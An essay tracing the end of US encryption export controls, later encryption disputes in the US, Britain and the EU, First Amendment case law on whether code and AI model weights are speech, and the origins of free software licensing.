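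Officials also gave commercial reasons for the change. In *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, the report to the president that accompanied the announcement, Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) wrote that foreign manufacturers were threatening American companies' markets and that online commerce needed strong encryption. They treated privacy and "individuals' rights" as interests to balance against public safety, and did not suggest that the old controls had violated anyone's rights.

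The size of the losses is less certain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, including indirect effects. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, although the controls might have discouraged companies from making it more secure. Politicians may have responded more to the fear of future losses than to sales already lost.

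Lost sales alone cannot explain why the government gave way in 1999, because companies had been complaining since at least 1993. By 1999, online commerce was much larger and most of the House supported SAFE. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, McCullagh (1999) doubted that the bill was enough to force the change, because senators who opposed it could filibuster and Clinton had threatened a veto. He suggested that Gore's presidential ambitions might have mattered, but noted that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and liability for the Y2K bug than about encryption.

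McCullagh's objection assumes that a bill has to be close to passing before it can influence an administration. Hamre complained that SAFE would abolish technical reviews and reporting after export. By giving up most of the other controls, the administration could keep those two and tell Congress that the bill was unnecessary. At the briefing, Steinberg presented the new policy as a more balanced alternative to the bills.

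Hamre told a reporter that corporate pressure was not behind the change. But the administration had spent the previous year consulting industry groups, including Americans for Computer Privacy, and the new rules gave their members most of what they wanted.

### Did foreign encryption make the controls pointless?

The foreign-availability explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern, in which officials dropped controls on products that buyers could easily get elsewhere, whoever the buyers were, and kept controls on products where the United States was still ahead.

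The best count comes from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), published three months before the announcement. The researchers searched the web and trade publications, asked for information on specialist mailing lists, and found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES, and on average the foreign products were as good as American ones. The project's web page at George Washington University, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the study as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the study, and the researchers presented it to Congress on the day it came out.

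The survey counted products, not users. Supporters of the controls admitted that strong foreign encryption existed but said that few people used it. They wanted to delay its spread, because the NSA could gain years of easy interception if popular American programs remained weak, even if determined buyers could find stronger products abroad. The existence of 149 more foreign products would not disprove this argument.

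Better evidence against the controls came from Brokat, a German company that sold encryption for online banking. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so they bought Brokat's product. Within four years it had half of the European internet banking market and was selling other kinds of software. The controls had helped a foreign competitor grow and had not kept strong encryption from the banks.

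Foreign availability is hard to separate from lost sales, since American companies lost sales because foreign customers had alternatives. But foreign availability alone cannot explain why Hamre's department insisted on licences for sales to governments, which could buy Swiss or Israeli products as easily as banks could.

Later changes were also a response to foreign competition. Companies worried that the European Union would let its own firms export freely within Europe and to certain other countries. In January 2000 the Commerce Department promised to act if that happened. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

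### Did law enforcement give up?

The controls might also have ended because the agencies that wanted them changed their minds. If so, we would expect the agencies to have found another way to read encrypted messages, or to have received something of similar value in return. In July 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about criminals' use of commercial encryption. In September she supported the new policy but admitted that it would mean "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption".

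Reno received little in return. The administration proposed a bill that would fund an FBI centre to help investigators with encrypted evidence and protect the government's decryption methods from disclosure at trial. McCullagh thought that this secrecy might explain the change. But the bill gave the police no new powers to obtain evidence, as Reno herself said. According to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), officials had removed a provision in an earlier draft for search warrants for keys without immediate notice to the suspect. The export rule took effect in January 2000, and a year later Congress had still not passed any encryption law, so the police lost the export controls before they had secured even the bill's modest help.

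The Defense Department may have had better reasons to agree. Hamre said that his department had written the first draft of the new strategy because it depended so heavily on computer networks. Cohen and colleagues reported that 95 per cent of the department's communications used public circuits or commercial software and hardware, so it stood to benefit from secure commercial products. But Hamre was responding to a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to the technology industry, which gave him a motive to call the strategy his department's idea. The *New York Times* reported that the White House had acted despite pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

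### What the rights arguments contributed

Industry's lost sales best explain the order of the concessions, the reasons officials gave for them and the October 2000 rule. The losses were credible because buyers could get encryption products from foreign suppliers, and the bills in Congress made it risky for the administration to do nothing. The Defense Department's cooperation then let the White House present the change as good for national security. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure and affected the treatment of source code, but the documents do not show how much weight officials gave it.

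Rights arguments contributed more to the coalition than this suggests. Privacy groups and companies such as Apple, IBM and Microsoft wrote jointly to Clinton about Clipper in 1993, citing "fundamental privacy and other constitutional rights". SAFE's stated purpose was to affirm Americans' rights to use and sell encryption as well as to relax export controls. Conservatives who distrusted federal surveillance could support the bill alongside liberals concerned about civil liberties and members with software companies in their districts. A bill that offered only higher software sales might have attracted fewer sponsors, though nobody can test that.

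Kehl and colleagues write that industry and civil liberties advocates got "virtually everything" they had asked for, but not all of the coalition's members thought they had won. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2001 that industry seemed satisfied but that privacy groups were still worried about government surveillance.

### Did the victory protect privacy?

Ending the controls allowed people to use strong encryption but did not guarantee that the services they used would provide it. Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging service, argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that companies gained much more than the public did.

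Whittaker begins with the Clinton administration's plan for a commercial internet. Online shops needed encryption to protect payments, but in 1997 the administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for online services and put no limits on companies' collection of personal data. Once the export controls ended, companies could choose where to use encryption. They quickly used it to protect credit card payments, but large email providers did not build in tools like PGP that would have kept messages private from the providers. The government could then ask companies for the data they had collected. Whittaker concludes that the legacy of the 1990s was to "trade privacy for encryption", and blames campaigners for treating the government as the only threat. She suspects that law enforcement accepted the end of the controls because it expected to get data from companies, but says she has no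 hard proof.

Whittaker credits Daniel Bernstein with helping to win the dispute, but Bernstein disagrees with Whittaker about the history and the campaigners' motives. He points out that Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls still applied and most encrypted web connections used weak keys. Companies such as credit bureaus had been building files on Americans since the 1960s. The growth of online commerce and corporate surveillance therefore did not depend on ending the controls. Bernstein also denies that campaigners worried only about governments. A well-known cypherpunk manifesto of 1993 warned about corporations too, and his lawyers' first brief mentioned high-tech criminals.

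Bernstein's objection matters for later campaigns because, if strong encryption had caused corporate surveillance, people who defend encryption might be making privacy worse. The Amazon figures are good evidence that it did not, but they do not refute Whittaker's narrower point that the victory left companies to decide whose messages would be private. Neither the First Amendment claim nor the industry's case for exports could have changed that, because both were arguments for removing a government rule, and neither gave companies a duty to protect their users.

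### Apple and the FBI

The 1990s settlement allowed companies to sell strong encryption, but it did not decide whether a government could order them to weaken it. The FBI raised that question in February 2016, after it failed to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI, which wanted new software that would switch off the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders in situations that no other law covers.

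Apple refused, saying that the software would endanger all its customers. A Pew poll found that 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should help, but later polls using other methods favoured Apple. A judge in Brooklyn ruled for the company in a similar case. In March the FBI found someone else who could open the phone, which contained nothing useful. The Justice Department dropped its demand before an appeals court could rule, so the legal question remained open.

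Schulze compared the arguments in this dispute with those about Clipper. He collected 22 documents on Clipper and 42 on Apple, including official statements, news stories and congressional hearings, by following references from one document to the next, and counted how often each argument appeared. Supporters of government access had hardly changed their case, though their examples shifted from drug traffickers in the 1990s to terrorists and child molesters in 2016. Across the two disputes, they said 39 times that the government should be able to read messages when it had a warrant or court order, and 27 times that encryption would prevent effective law enforcement.

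The opponents' arguments changed more. Damage to American business appeared 21 times in the Clipper documents and once in the Apple documents, although Schulze collected almost twice as many documents on the Apple dispute. In 2016 opponents talked instead about hackers, data theft and the danger to millions of phones. Arguments about privacy and civil liberties appeared in both disputes, 24 times in all.

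Schulze warns that his counts do not generalize beyond these documents, and they don't measure which arguments persuaded people. The drop in economic arguments is still large enough to consider despite these limits. Apple was already free to sell its phones abroad, so it could not complain about lost exports as software companies had in the 1990s. It could still win support with another consequence argument, that weaker encryption would make its customers less safe.

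### Britain and the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. Services that use end-to-end encryption cannot read their users' messages, so they would have to scan each message on the user's phone before encrypting it. Whittaker lists the proposal among the laws she thinks threaten encryption. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the EU's member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, leaving them to negotiate a final text with the Parliament in 2026.

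Britain has gone further. Its Investigatory Powers Act lets the Home Office issue a secret order, called a technical capability notice, that requires a company to change its service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Apple received one in January 2025 covering data that customers store on iCloud, including data protected by Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys on customers' own devices. According to The Record, Apple cannot read data protected by this feature even when it receives a lawful request. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British customers rather than build a way in.

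Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. A later court filing, reported by Computer Weekly, indicated that the order covered all data customers stored on iCloud, not just data under Advanced Data Protection. It also applied to customers worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the US government objected and, in August 2025, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

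By October the Home Office had issued a new order. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group that had supported Bernstein's lawsuit, noted that the order reportedly applied only to British users but said this made it no better. Apple's first challenge failed, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, reported that the tribunal gave notice of a second complaint from Apple in August 2026. Privacy International's separate case against the secrecy and lawfulness of the orders is still open, according to its *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

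Civil liberties groups have argued throughout that the orders violate everyone's right to privacy. The only concession so far seems to be for customers outside Britain, after the US government intervened on their behalf.

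## Is computer code protected speech, and does that cover AI model weights?

US courts have accepted since the 1990s that some computer code is speech, but this has seldom been enough to defeat a restriction on it. Courts have not settled whether AI model weights are speech. The reasoning in the code cases suggests that judges would find weights less expressive than source code, and would let the government restrict them if it had good evidence of a serious danger.

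The slogan "code is speech" concerns what lawyers call *coverage*. The First Amendment covers an activity if the government must justify restrictions on it to a court under heightened scrutiny. It protects the activity only if that justification fails. The First Amendment covers advertising, for instance, but governments can still restrict a good deal of it.

### The encryption cases

Philip Karn, an engineer, got the first ruling. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's book, which included source code for several encryption methods. Officials told him that the book needed no licence, but that a floppy disk with the same code on it was a munition. Karn sued, and in 1996 Judge Charles Richey, in Washington, ruled for the government. Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the disk. But he found that officials wanted to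 control it because people could encrypt messages with it, whatever ideas it expressed, so he applied only intermediate scrutiny. He also refused to review the president's judgement that the spread of encryption would harm national security. The appeals court sent the case back after licensing moved to the Commerce Department, and never ruled on the speech claim.

Bernstein did better for a while. A trial judge in California ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. She also described object code as a protected language. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers this a mistake. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her about source code in 1999, by two votes to one, but did not decide whether object code was protected because the record contained no evidence that anyone used it to communicate.

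Judge Bright, one of the two judges in the majority, wrote separately that source code also controls computers and is not protected in that respect. Because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion and never reheard the case, the ruling is not binding, although later courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They reasoned that code's ability to make a computer do things affects how much the government may restrict it, but does not remove it from the First Amendment. *Junger v. Daley*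 is still the strongest precedent for people who say that code is speech, although the court did not decide whether the export rules could stand and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny.

### Why Corley lost

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit decided whether a restriction on code could stand. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted the source and object code of DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection.

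The judges thought the answer depended on whom the programmer was addressing. A programmer who uses code to command a computer is not speaking. The court had reached that conclusion a year earlier in a case about a program that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. Code that reaches an ordinary user may be speech if it engages the user's mind, but requiring the user to click a button is not enough. When programmers share code with one another, both source code and object code are speech because both can convey information that a person can understand.

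The First Amendment covered DeCSS, but Corley still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because the law targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs, not anything it expressed.

*Corley* is probably a better guide than *Bernstein* to what would happen to someone who released dangerous software today. The ruling is still in force, and the judges followed their argument through to a result. The harm in that case was only the copying of films on DVD, and a court that would stop people from posting a program for that would probably also stop them from posting one that disables hospitals, if the government could prove that the program works.

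### The 3D-printed gun case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company had already sued the federal government, but *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal, notes that the case settled before the courts resolved the speech question. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. In November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's licence.

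The company lost its challenge in February 2026, in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Judge Krause wrote that code can be speech, but that a court cannot assume it is, because code is inherently functional. Anyone who wants First Amendment coverage has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Krause told judges to consider:

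- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and to whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company's complaint supplied none of this. It listed file types without explaining which ones a printer could use, what they contained or what customers did with them. The judges could not tell whether "files concerning" the Liberator were printing instructions or a history of the gun. The New Jersey law applies only to code that can program a printer, so the company had not shown which of its files the law restricted. On expression, it claimed only that the files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which the judges dismissed as a bare conclusion.

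The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, but the company declined. It may have wanted a ruling on principle, since it had argued in the trial court that all code is protected expression. If so, that choice lost it the case, because the Third Circuit upheld a dismissal that bars the company from trying again.

Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank. If everything that can teach were speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

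The company also argued that its files were "information", and that the Supreme Court has treated sharing information as speech. Krause thought the files were more like navigational charts. An earlier court had compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, which people rely on as a product, and had contrasted the chart with a book about mushrooms, which it regarded as pure expression. This part of the opinion may matter more for AI than the part about guns, because defenders of open-weight models also describe weights as information.

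Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the Third Circuit's ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. The companies gained something because the court had never before decided whether the First Amendment can cover code. But they have to prove more there than in the Sixth Circuit.

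### How deep is the disagreement between courts?

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the conflict as one about the order in which courts consider what code communicates and what it does. In *Junger*, the judges first asked whether code communicates, and considered what it does only when deciding how much regulation to allow. In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit considered what the code does before deciding whether the First Amendment applied. The order determines who has to produce evidence first. Under *Junger*, the government has to justify its rule as soon as the plaintiff shows that the code communicates something. Under the Third Circuit's test, a plaintiff has to explain an unfamiliar technology in the complaint, before either side has gathered evidence.

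The petition also claims, less convincingly, that there is a broad consensus against the Third Circuit. It cites the D.C. Circuit's remark in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) that every appeals court to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech. But neither side in *Green* disputed coverage, so the judges did not have to examine it closely. *Corley* supports both sides, because the Second Circuit treated code as speech between programmers but not when it merely commands a machine. The Third Circuit's clear conflict is with *Junger*. Its approach may be spreading, though. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive, applied the same five considerations in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief.

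As of early December, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would hear *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), petition 26-184. The docket shows that the company filed in August and that New Jersey waived its right to respond. On 24 September the Court asked the state for a response anyway, which usually means that at least one justice wants a closer look. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November.

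The Court might find the case unattractive even if it wants to settle the question. Half the petition is about a dispute between courts in Texas and New Jersey over which should have heard the lawsuit. The company also failed to identify the files the law restricts, so it might lose even under *Junger*.

### TikTok and national security

Unlike the code cases, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how the present Supreme Court weighs speech against national security, although it concerned a platform and not the publication of code. Congress had banned TikTok from operating in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. TikTok and some of its users argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech.

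The D.C. Circuit agreed that the law burdened expression but found that it met heightened scrutiny (Congressional Research Service, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*). It accepted two dangers, Chinese data collection and covert manipulation of what users see (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *TikTok v. Garland*). The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later by nine votes to none (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The justices accepted that TikTok gave more than 170 million Americans "a distinctive and expansive outlet for expression" (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*). They assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and decided that the danger of China collecting Americans' data justified the law.

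The justices left aside the worry about manipulation, which concerns what people say on the platform and so might have required strict scrutiny. Justice Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was correct but thought the law would survive a stricter test. Justice Sotomayor thought the Court should have held that the First Amendment applied instead of assuming that it did.

Someone drafting a law on AI models could learn from this to target what a model enables people to do and avoid mentioning the content of its output. The Court also deferred to Congress's prediction about how China might misuse the data, without requiring proof that it had already done so. A government that fears a future AI-assisted attack would want the same deference but might not get it. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they were reviewing a law that Congress had passed after gathering evidence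 about one company, not a rule that an agency had written for a whole industry.

The ruling also did not produce the ban. President Trump, who had asked the Court to delay it, put off enforcement after taking office.

### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein was responding to a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department from the Center for Democracy and Technology, the software organization Mozilla and others. They cited the encryption cases and warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein argued that the cases do not go that far, because *Bernstein* established only that code can be speech and left open whether any particular code is.

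Rozenshtein compared the Python source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Someone who knows basic Python can quickly follow the source code, while even an expert can't make sense of the weights. People share source code partly to explain something to one another, but they share weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein calls weights instructions, which is slightly imprecise, but his argument depends only on what people use them for.

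The claim that nobody can read weights is weaker support than it appears for the view that weights are not speech. Nobody can read a film file either, since it is also a long list of numbers that only a machine can interpret, but a law against distributing a film would restrict speech. The difference must be in the output, because a film file reproduces what a film-maker chose to express, while a model produces text that no one wrote in advance.

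Courts and scholars disagree about whether that text is speech. Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that the answers of a system like ChatGPT express neither the user's ideas nor the developer's, just as a child's remarks don't express the parents' ideas. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be pure speech, so restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, criticizes a judge who was not convinced that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge was ruling at an early stage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company, so the decision settled little.

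Rozenshtein also dismisses object code too quickly. He writes that later courts have avoided treating it as protected expression, but in *Corley* the court treated object code as speech when one programmer shares it with another. If object code can be speech between specialists, someone could argue that weights can be too.

### The case for covering weights

The most promising argument for coverage may be that weights are scientific data. Reading raw DNA sequencer output is no more enlightening than reading weights, but a ban on publishing DNA sequences would look like a ban on publishing science. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run models, not to describe the world. The Third Circuit's comparison with navigational charts supports him, since judges treated charts as products even though they are full of accurate data.

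That answer works well for the large models that companies release for general use, but less well for a small model that a laboratory publishes so that others can study how it works. Researchers in *interpretability* need the weights to find out how a model represents facts or reaches its answers. A test that considers how people use the code could therefore protect some weights and not others. This may be more sensible than a general rule, but it would make it hard for anyone to know whether particular weights are protected before going to court.

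Another argument relies on the rights of users. The government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, because the ban would stop people from playing the game. Perhaps it also cannot stop people from getting a model that they use to write or find information. Rozenshtein accepts the principle but notes that most people use models hosted by a company, so they do not need the weights. Salib thinks that model outputs are not protected speech, but that rules on tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers, still face a less demanding form of First Amendment review.

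Hosted access is not always an adequate substitute for running a model privately. A journalist may not want a company to see sensitive documents, and a novelist may use a provider that blocks violent scenes. These users would have a better claim than a developer who only wants wider distribution, although a court could still decide that a serious danger outweighs their claim.

Publishing weights can itself be a message. Someone might release a model to protest against AI regulation, as people burned draft cards to protest against the Vietnam War. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card because the government had an important reason for the law that was unrelated to the protest. Rozenshtein expects a court to apply the same test to weights. This free-speech argument is therefore unlikely to defeat a law that targets a model's capabilities,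 though it might defeat a law aimed at the protest.

Advocates of open models often make a broader claim. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models. That may be true, but it leaves open how much the government may restrict them. Another Lawfare article argues that a restriction on sharing weights would be lawful even if the weights had some expressive content, because the government would be targeting their dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point less formally in *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a response to people who in 2026 wanted to treat models as speech. He grants that code is speech but replies that governments already regulate a lot of speech.

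Even if the government won the argument about speech, it might still be unable to regulate weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that a licensing scheme must also comply with administrative law, including the limits of the authority Congress has given the agency. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

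### A licence that could survive either answer

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. He suggests that lawmakers need not wait for the courts to settle the question.

The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system. The Court said that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt court ruling before a refusal becomes final. The Ninth Circuit panel found similar faults in the encryption licence that Bernstein challenged. Licences that don't depend on what people say need fewer protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required clear criteria and effective judicial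 review for park permits, but not the rest of the *Freedman* procedure.

Including the full set gives the licence a good chance of surviving if courts decide that weights are speech. If they decide the opposite, the government has accepted deadlines and a burden of proof that it did not need. The deadlines could be a real problem, because testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities takes time, and an official who runs out of time may have to approve a release that nobody can reverse. The scheme would work better if developers had to submit a model for testing well before they planned to publish it. Even then, the licensing office would need evidence that the particular model was dangerous.

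### One laboratory, three publications

Suppose a university laboratory trains a language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It wants to publish the training code, the weights and a paper explaining the method. Congress has passed a law requiring a federal licence to publish any of these for a model with this ability.

| Test | Training code | Weights | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
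| *Bernstein* panel, 1999 (withdrawn) | Speech, because researchers use it to explain methods | Open; the laboratory needs evidence that people communicate through weights | Speech |
| *Junger*, 2000 | Speech | Unclear; nobody reads weights as musicians read a score | Speech |
| *Corley*, 2001 | Speech between programmers | Mostly commands to a computer; perhaps speech between researchers | Speech |
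| *Defense Distributed*, 2026 | Probably speech, if the laboratory explains who reads it and why | Probably not speech, unless the laboratory shows a research use | Speech; the test for code does not apply |

The First Amendment covers the training code in every row of the table, and the licence requirement would face intermediate scrutiny under *Junger* and *Corley*. The government might well lose, because officials would struggle to show that the licence materially reduces the danger. Similar training scripts are already public, and an attacker who downloads this one still needs the data and a great deal of computing power.

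The weights are easier to restrict than the training code. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a judge would note that they are numbers, that most people who download them load them straight into a computer, and that their main purpose is to run the model. The laboratory could improve its chances by describing in detail how other scientists would study them, evidence of a kind Defense Distributed did not offer. Even then, the government could still win, as the film studios did against Corley, by showing that the law targets what the weights can do. The evidence of danger should be stronger than for the training code, because an attacker can use the weights at once. The government's case would be much weaker if equally capable weights were already available from abroad, because its licence requirement would prevent very little.

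The paper has the strongest protection. A rule requiring permission to publish an article because of its subject would have to meet the very high standard for a prior restraint. Export rules already reflect some of this caution. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog about the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models notes that the rules do not apply to software that is already widely distributed, and connects this exception with First Amendment values.

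Legal protection does not always match danger. If the paper explained a new and much cheaper way to train such models, it could help a well-funded foreign government more than the weights would. But a court would probably let officials require a license to release the weights but not let them restrict the paper.

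## What did moral arguments achieve in the disputes over software licences and patents?

Moral arguments led to the licence that covers Linux and much other widely used software, but arguments about cost and quality did more to persuade companies to adopt that software. In the European dispute over software patents, many campaigners held the same moral convictions but argued mainly about innovation and small firms. They won the vote partly because large companies on the other side came to prefer no law to an amended one.

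The plaintiffs in the code cases wanted the government to leave them alone. Richard Stallman, the American programmer who founded the free software movement, instead claimed a right against other programmers. He thought that everyone who uses a program should be able to study, change and share it, and that a company wrongs its customers by keeping the source code secret. The First Amendment limits only governments, so Stallman had to find another way to enforce his claim.

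### Stallman's claim

Stallman recalls in *The GNU Project* that when he joined the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1971, programmers there shared code as cooks share recipes. By the early 1980s that community had collapsed, and manufacturers were asking people to sign nondisclosure agreements. The lab's printer lacked features its users wanted, but someone who had the source code of its control program refused to give Stallman a copy. He decided that anyone who signed a nondisclosure agreement was promising not to help other people. In 1983 he announced GNU, an operating system that everyone would be free to copy and change.

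In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), Stallman based the GNU project on the Golden Rule. If he liked a program, he wrote, "I must share it with other people who like it". He rejected the objection that authors have a natural right to control their work. He argued that legislatures created copyright and patents to benefit the public, so the public can judge these laws by whether they do.

Stallman's GNU Manifesto combines moral arguments with predictions about the effects of free software. He predicted that programmers would stop duplicating one another's work, that students could learn from real systems, and that users could hire anyone they liked to make changes. Even his moral argument depends partly on effects. He wrote that restricting a program reduces the wealth people get from it, and he appealed to Kantian ethics in arguing that if everyone grew rich this way, everyone would end up poorer.

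The movement later defined free software by four freedoms, which it numbers from zero:

- to run the program for any purpose (freedom 0)
- to study how the program works and change it (freedom 1)
- to pass on copies (freedom 2)
- to pass on modified copies (freedom 3)

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. Programmers may sell free software, because "free" refers to freedom rather than price. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) quotes the movement's advice to think of "free speech", not "free beer".

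Stallman's later position is more clearly a rights argument. In a 2007 essay, he imagined a powerful and reliable program that users were not allowed to change or share, and said he would do without it.

One objection is that customers who agree to keep the source code secret, or never to see it, have consented, since nobody has to buy the program. Stallman replies that the promise also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a friend who needs a copy. This reply works better against a ban on sharing than against secrecy, because a developer who only withholds source code does not stop customers from using what they already have to help others.

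Supporters of free software also disagree about whose freedom matters. *On technological liberty* (Edge, 2019) describes a talk in which Andrew Wilson applied the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, roughly the absence of outside constraint, and positive liberty. Wilson linked negative liberty to permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with the code, including build closed-source products from it. He linked positive liberty to licences that have rules against hoarding source code. He thought the movement needed both.

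### From a moral claim to a copyright condition

Stallman had seen what happened without such rules when MIT released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a permissive licence. Computer companies added it to their own versions of the Unix operating system and shipped only the object code. X was free software when it left MIT, but most of its users had none of the four freedoms.

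Stallman's solution was *copyleft*, a licence condition that modified versions, when distributed, must carry the same freedoms. It relies on ordinary copyright, under which anyone other than a program's author needs permission to copy, modify or distribute it. The GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989 and revised in 1991, gives that permission on condition that distributors pass on the source code and the same permissions. A company that rejects Stallman's ethics still has to comply, because otherwise it is copying without permission.

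Stallman's essay collection *Free Software, Free Society* (2002) describes an early success. NeXT, Steve Jobs's computer company, had extended GNU's compiler to handle the Objective-C language. It wanted to keep the extension's code secret and let users combine it with the compiler themselves. The GNU project's lawyer said this would violate the GPL, and NeXT released the code.

### What a company owes when it ships a device

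Suppose a firm sells a home router that runs on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. The firm rewrites some of the kernel's networking code and adds its own separate program that shows the router's owner a settings page.

The firm owes nobody any source code while it tests the router in its own offices, because the condition applies only to distribution. Once it sells a router, it must include the complete source code of its modified kernel or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it at the cost of copying. The source code must include the scripts used to control compilation and installation. The firm can charge any price for the router, but it cannot charge for a licence to the kernel or stop a customer from posting the code online, where competitors can use it.

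The firm can keep the settings program secret if it is a separate work. If the firm builds it into the kernel, the GPL will probably cover it too. Lawyers still argue about cases in between, such as a secret driver that the kernel loads while it is running.

If the firm refuses to supply the source code, it loses its permission under the GPL, and every router it sells after that infringes the copyright of the people who wrote the kernel. They can ask a court to stop the sales. The court has to decide only whether the firm copied the program without permission, not whether router owners have a moral right to source code.

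| What the router's owner can demand | Permissive licence | GPL version 2 | GPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the firm's kernel changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information needed to install a changed kernel on the same router | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Source code of a separate settings program | No | No | No |

The table describes what the owner should receive, but only the author can clearly sue. Copyright law gave the programmer the right that Stallman thought belonged to the user.

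### The choice of the name "open source"

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, which was losing ground to Microsoft's. A few weeks later a group of free software supporters met in Palo Alto to discuss how to use the publicity. Christine Peterson, who ran a technology think tank, suggested the term "open source". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens then founded the Open Source Initiative, which adapted its definition from guidelines that Perens had edited for Debian, a version of Linux.

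The new name, "open source", avoided the word "free", which English speakers kept taking to mean that the software cost nothing. The founders also wanted to drop the moralizing they associated with free software and sell the idea on business grounds, using consequence arguments. Raymond argued that when many programmers can read the code, someone will quickly find and fix each bug. Companies would get more reliable software, pay less for it, and avoid dependence on one supplier.

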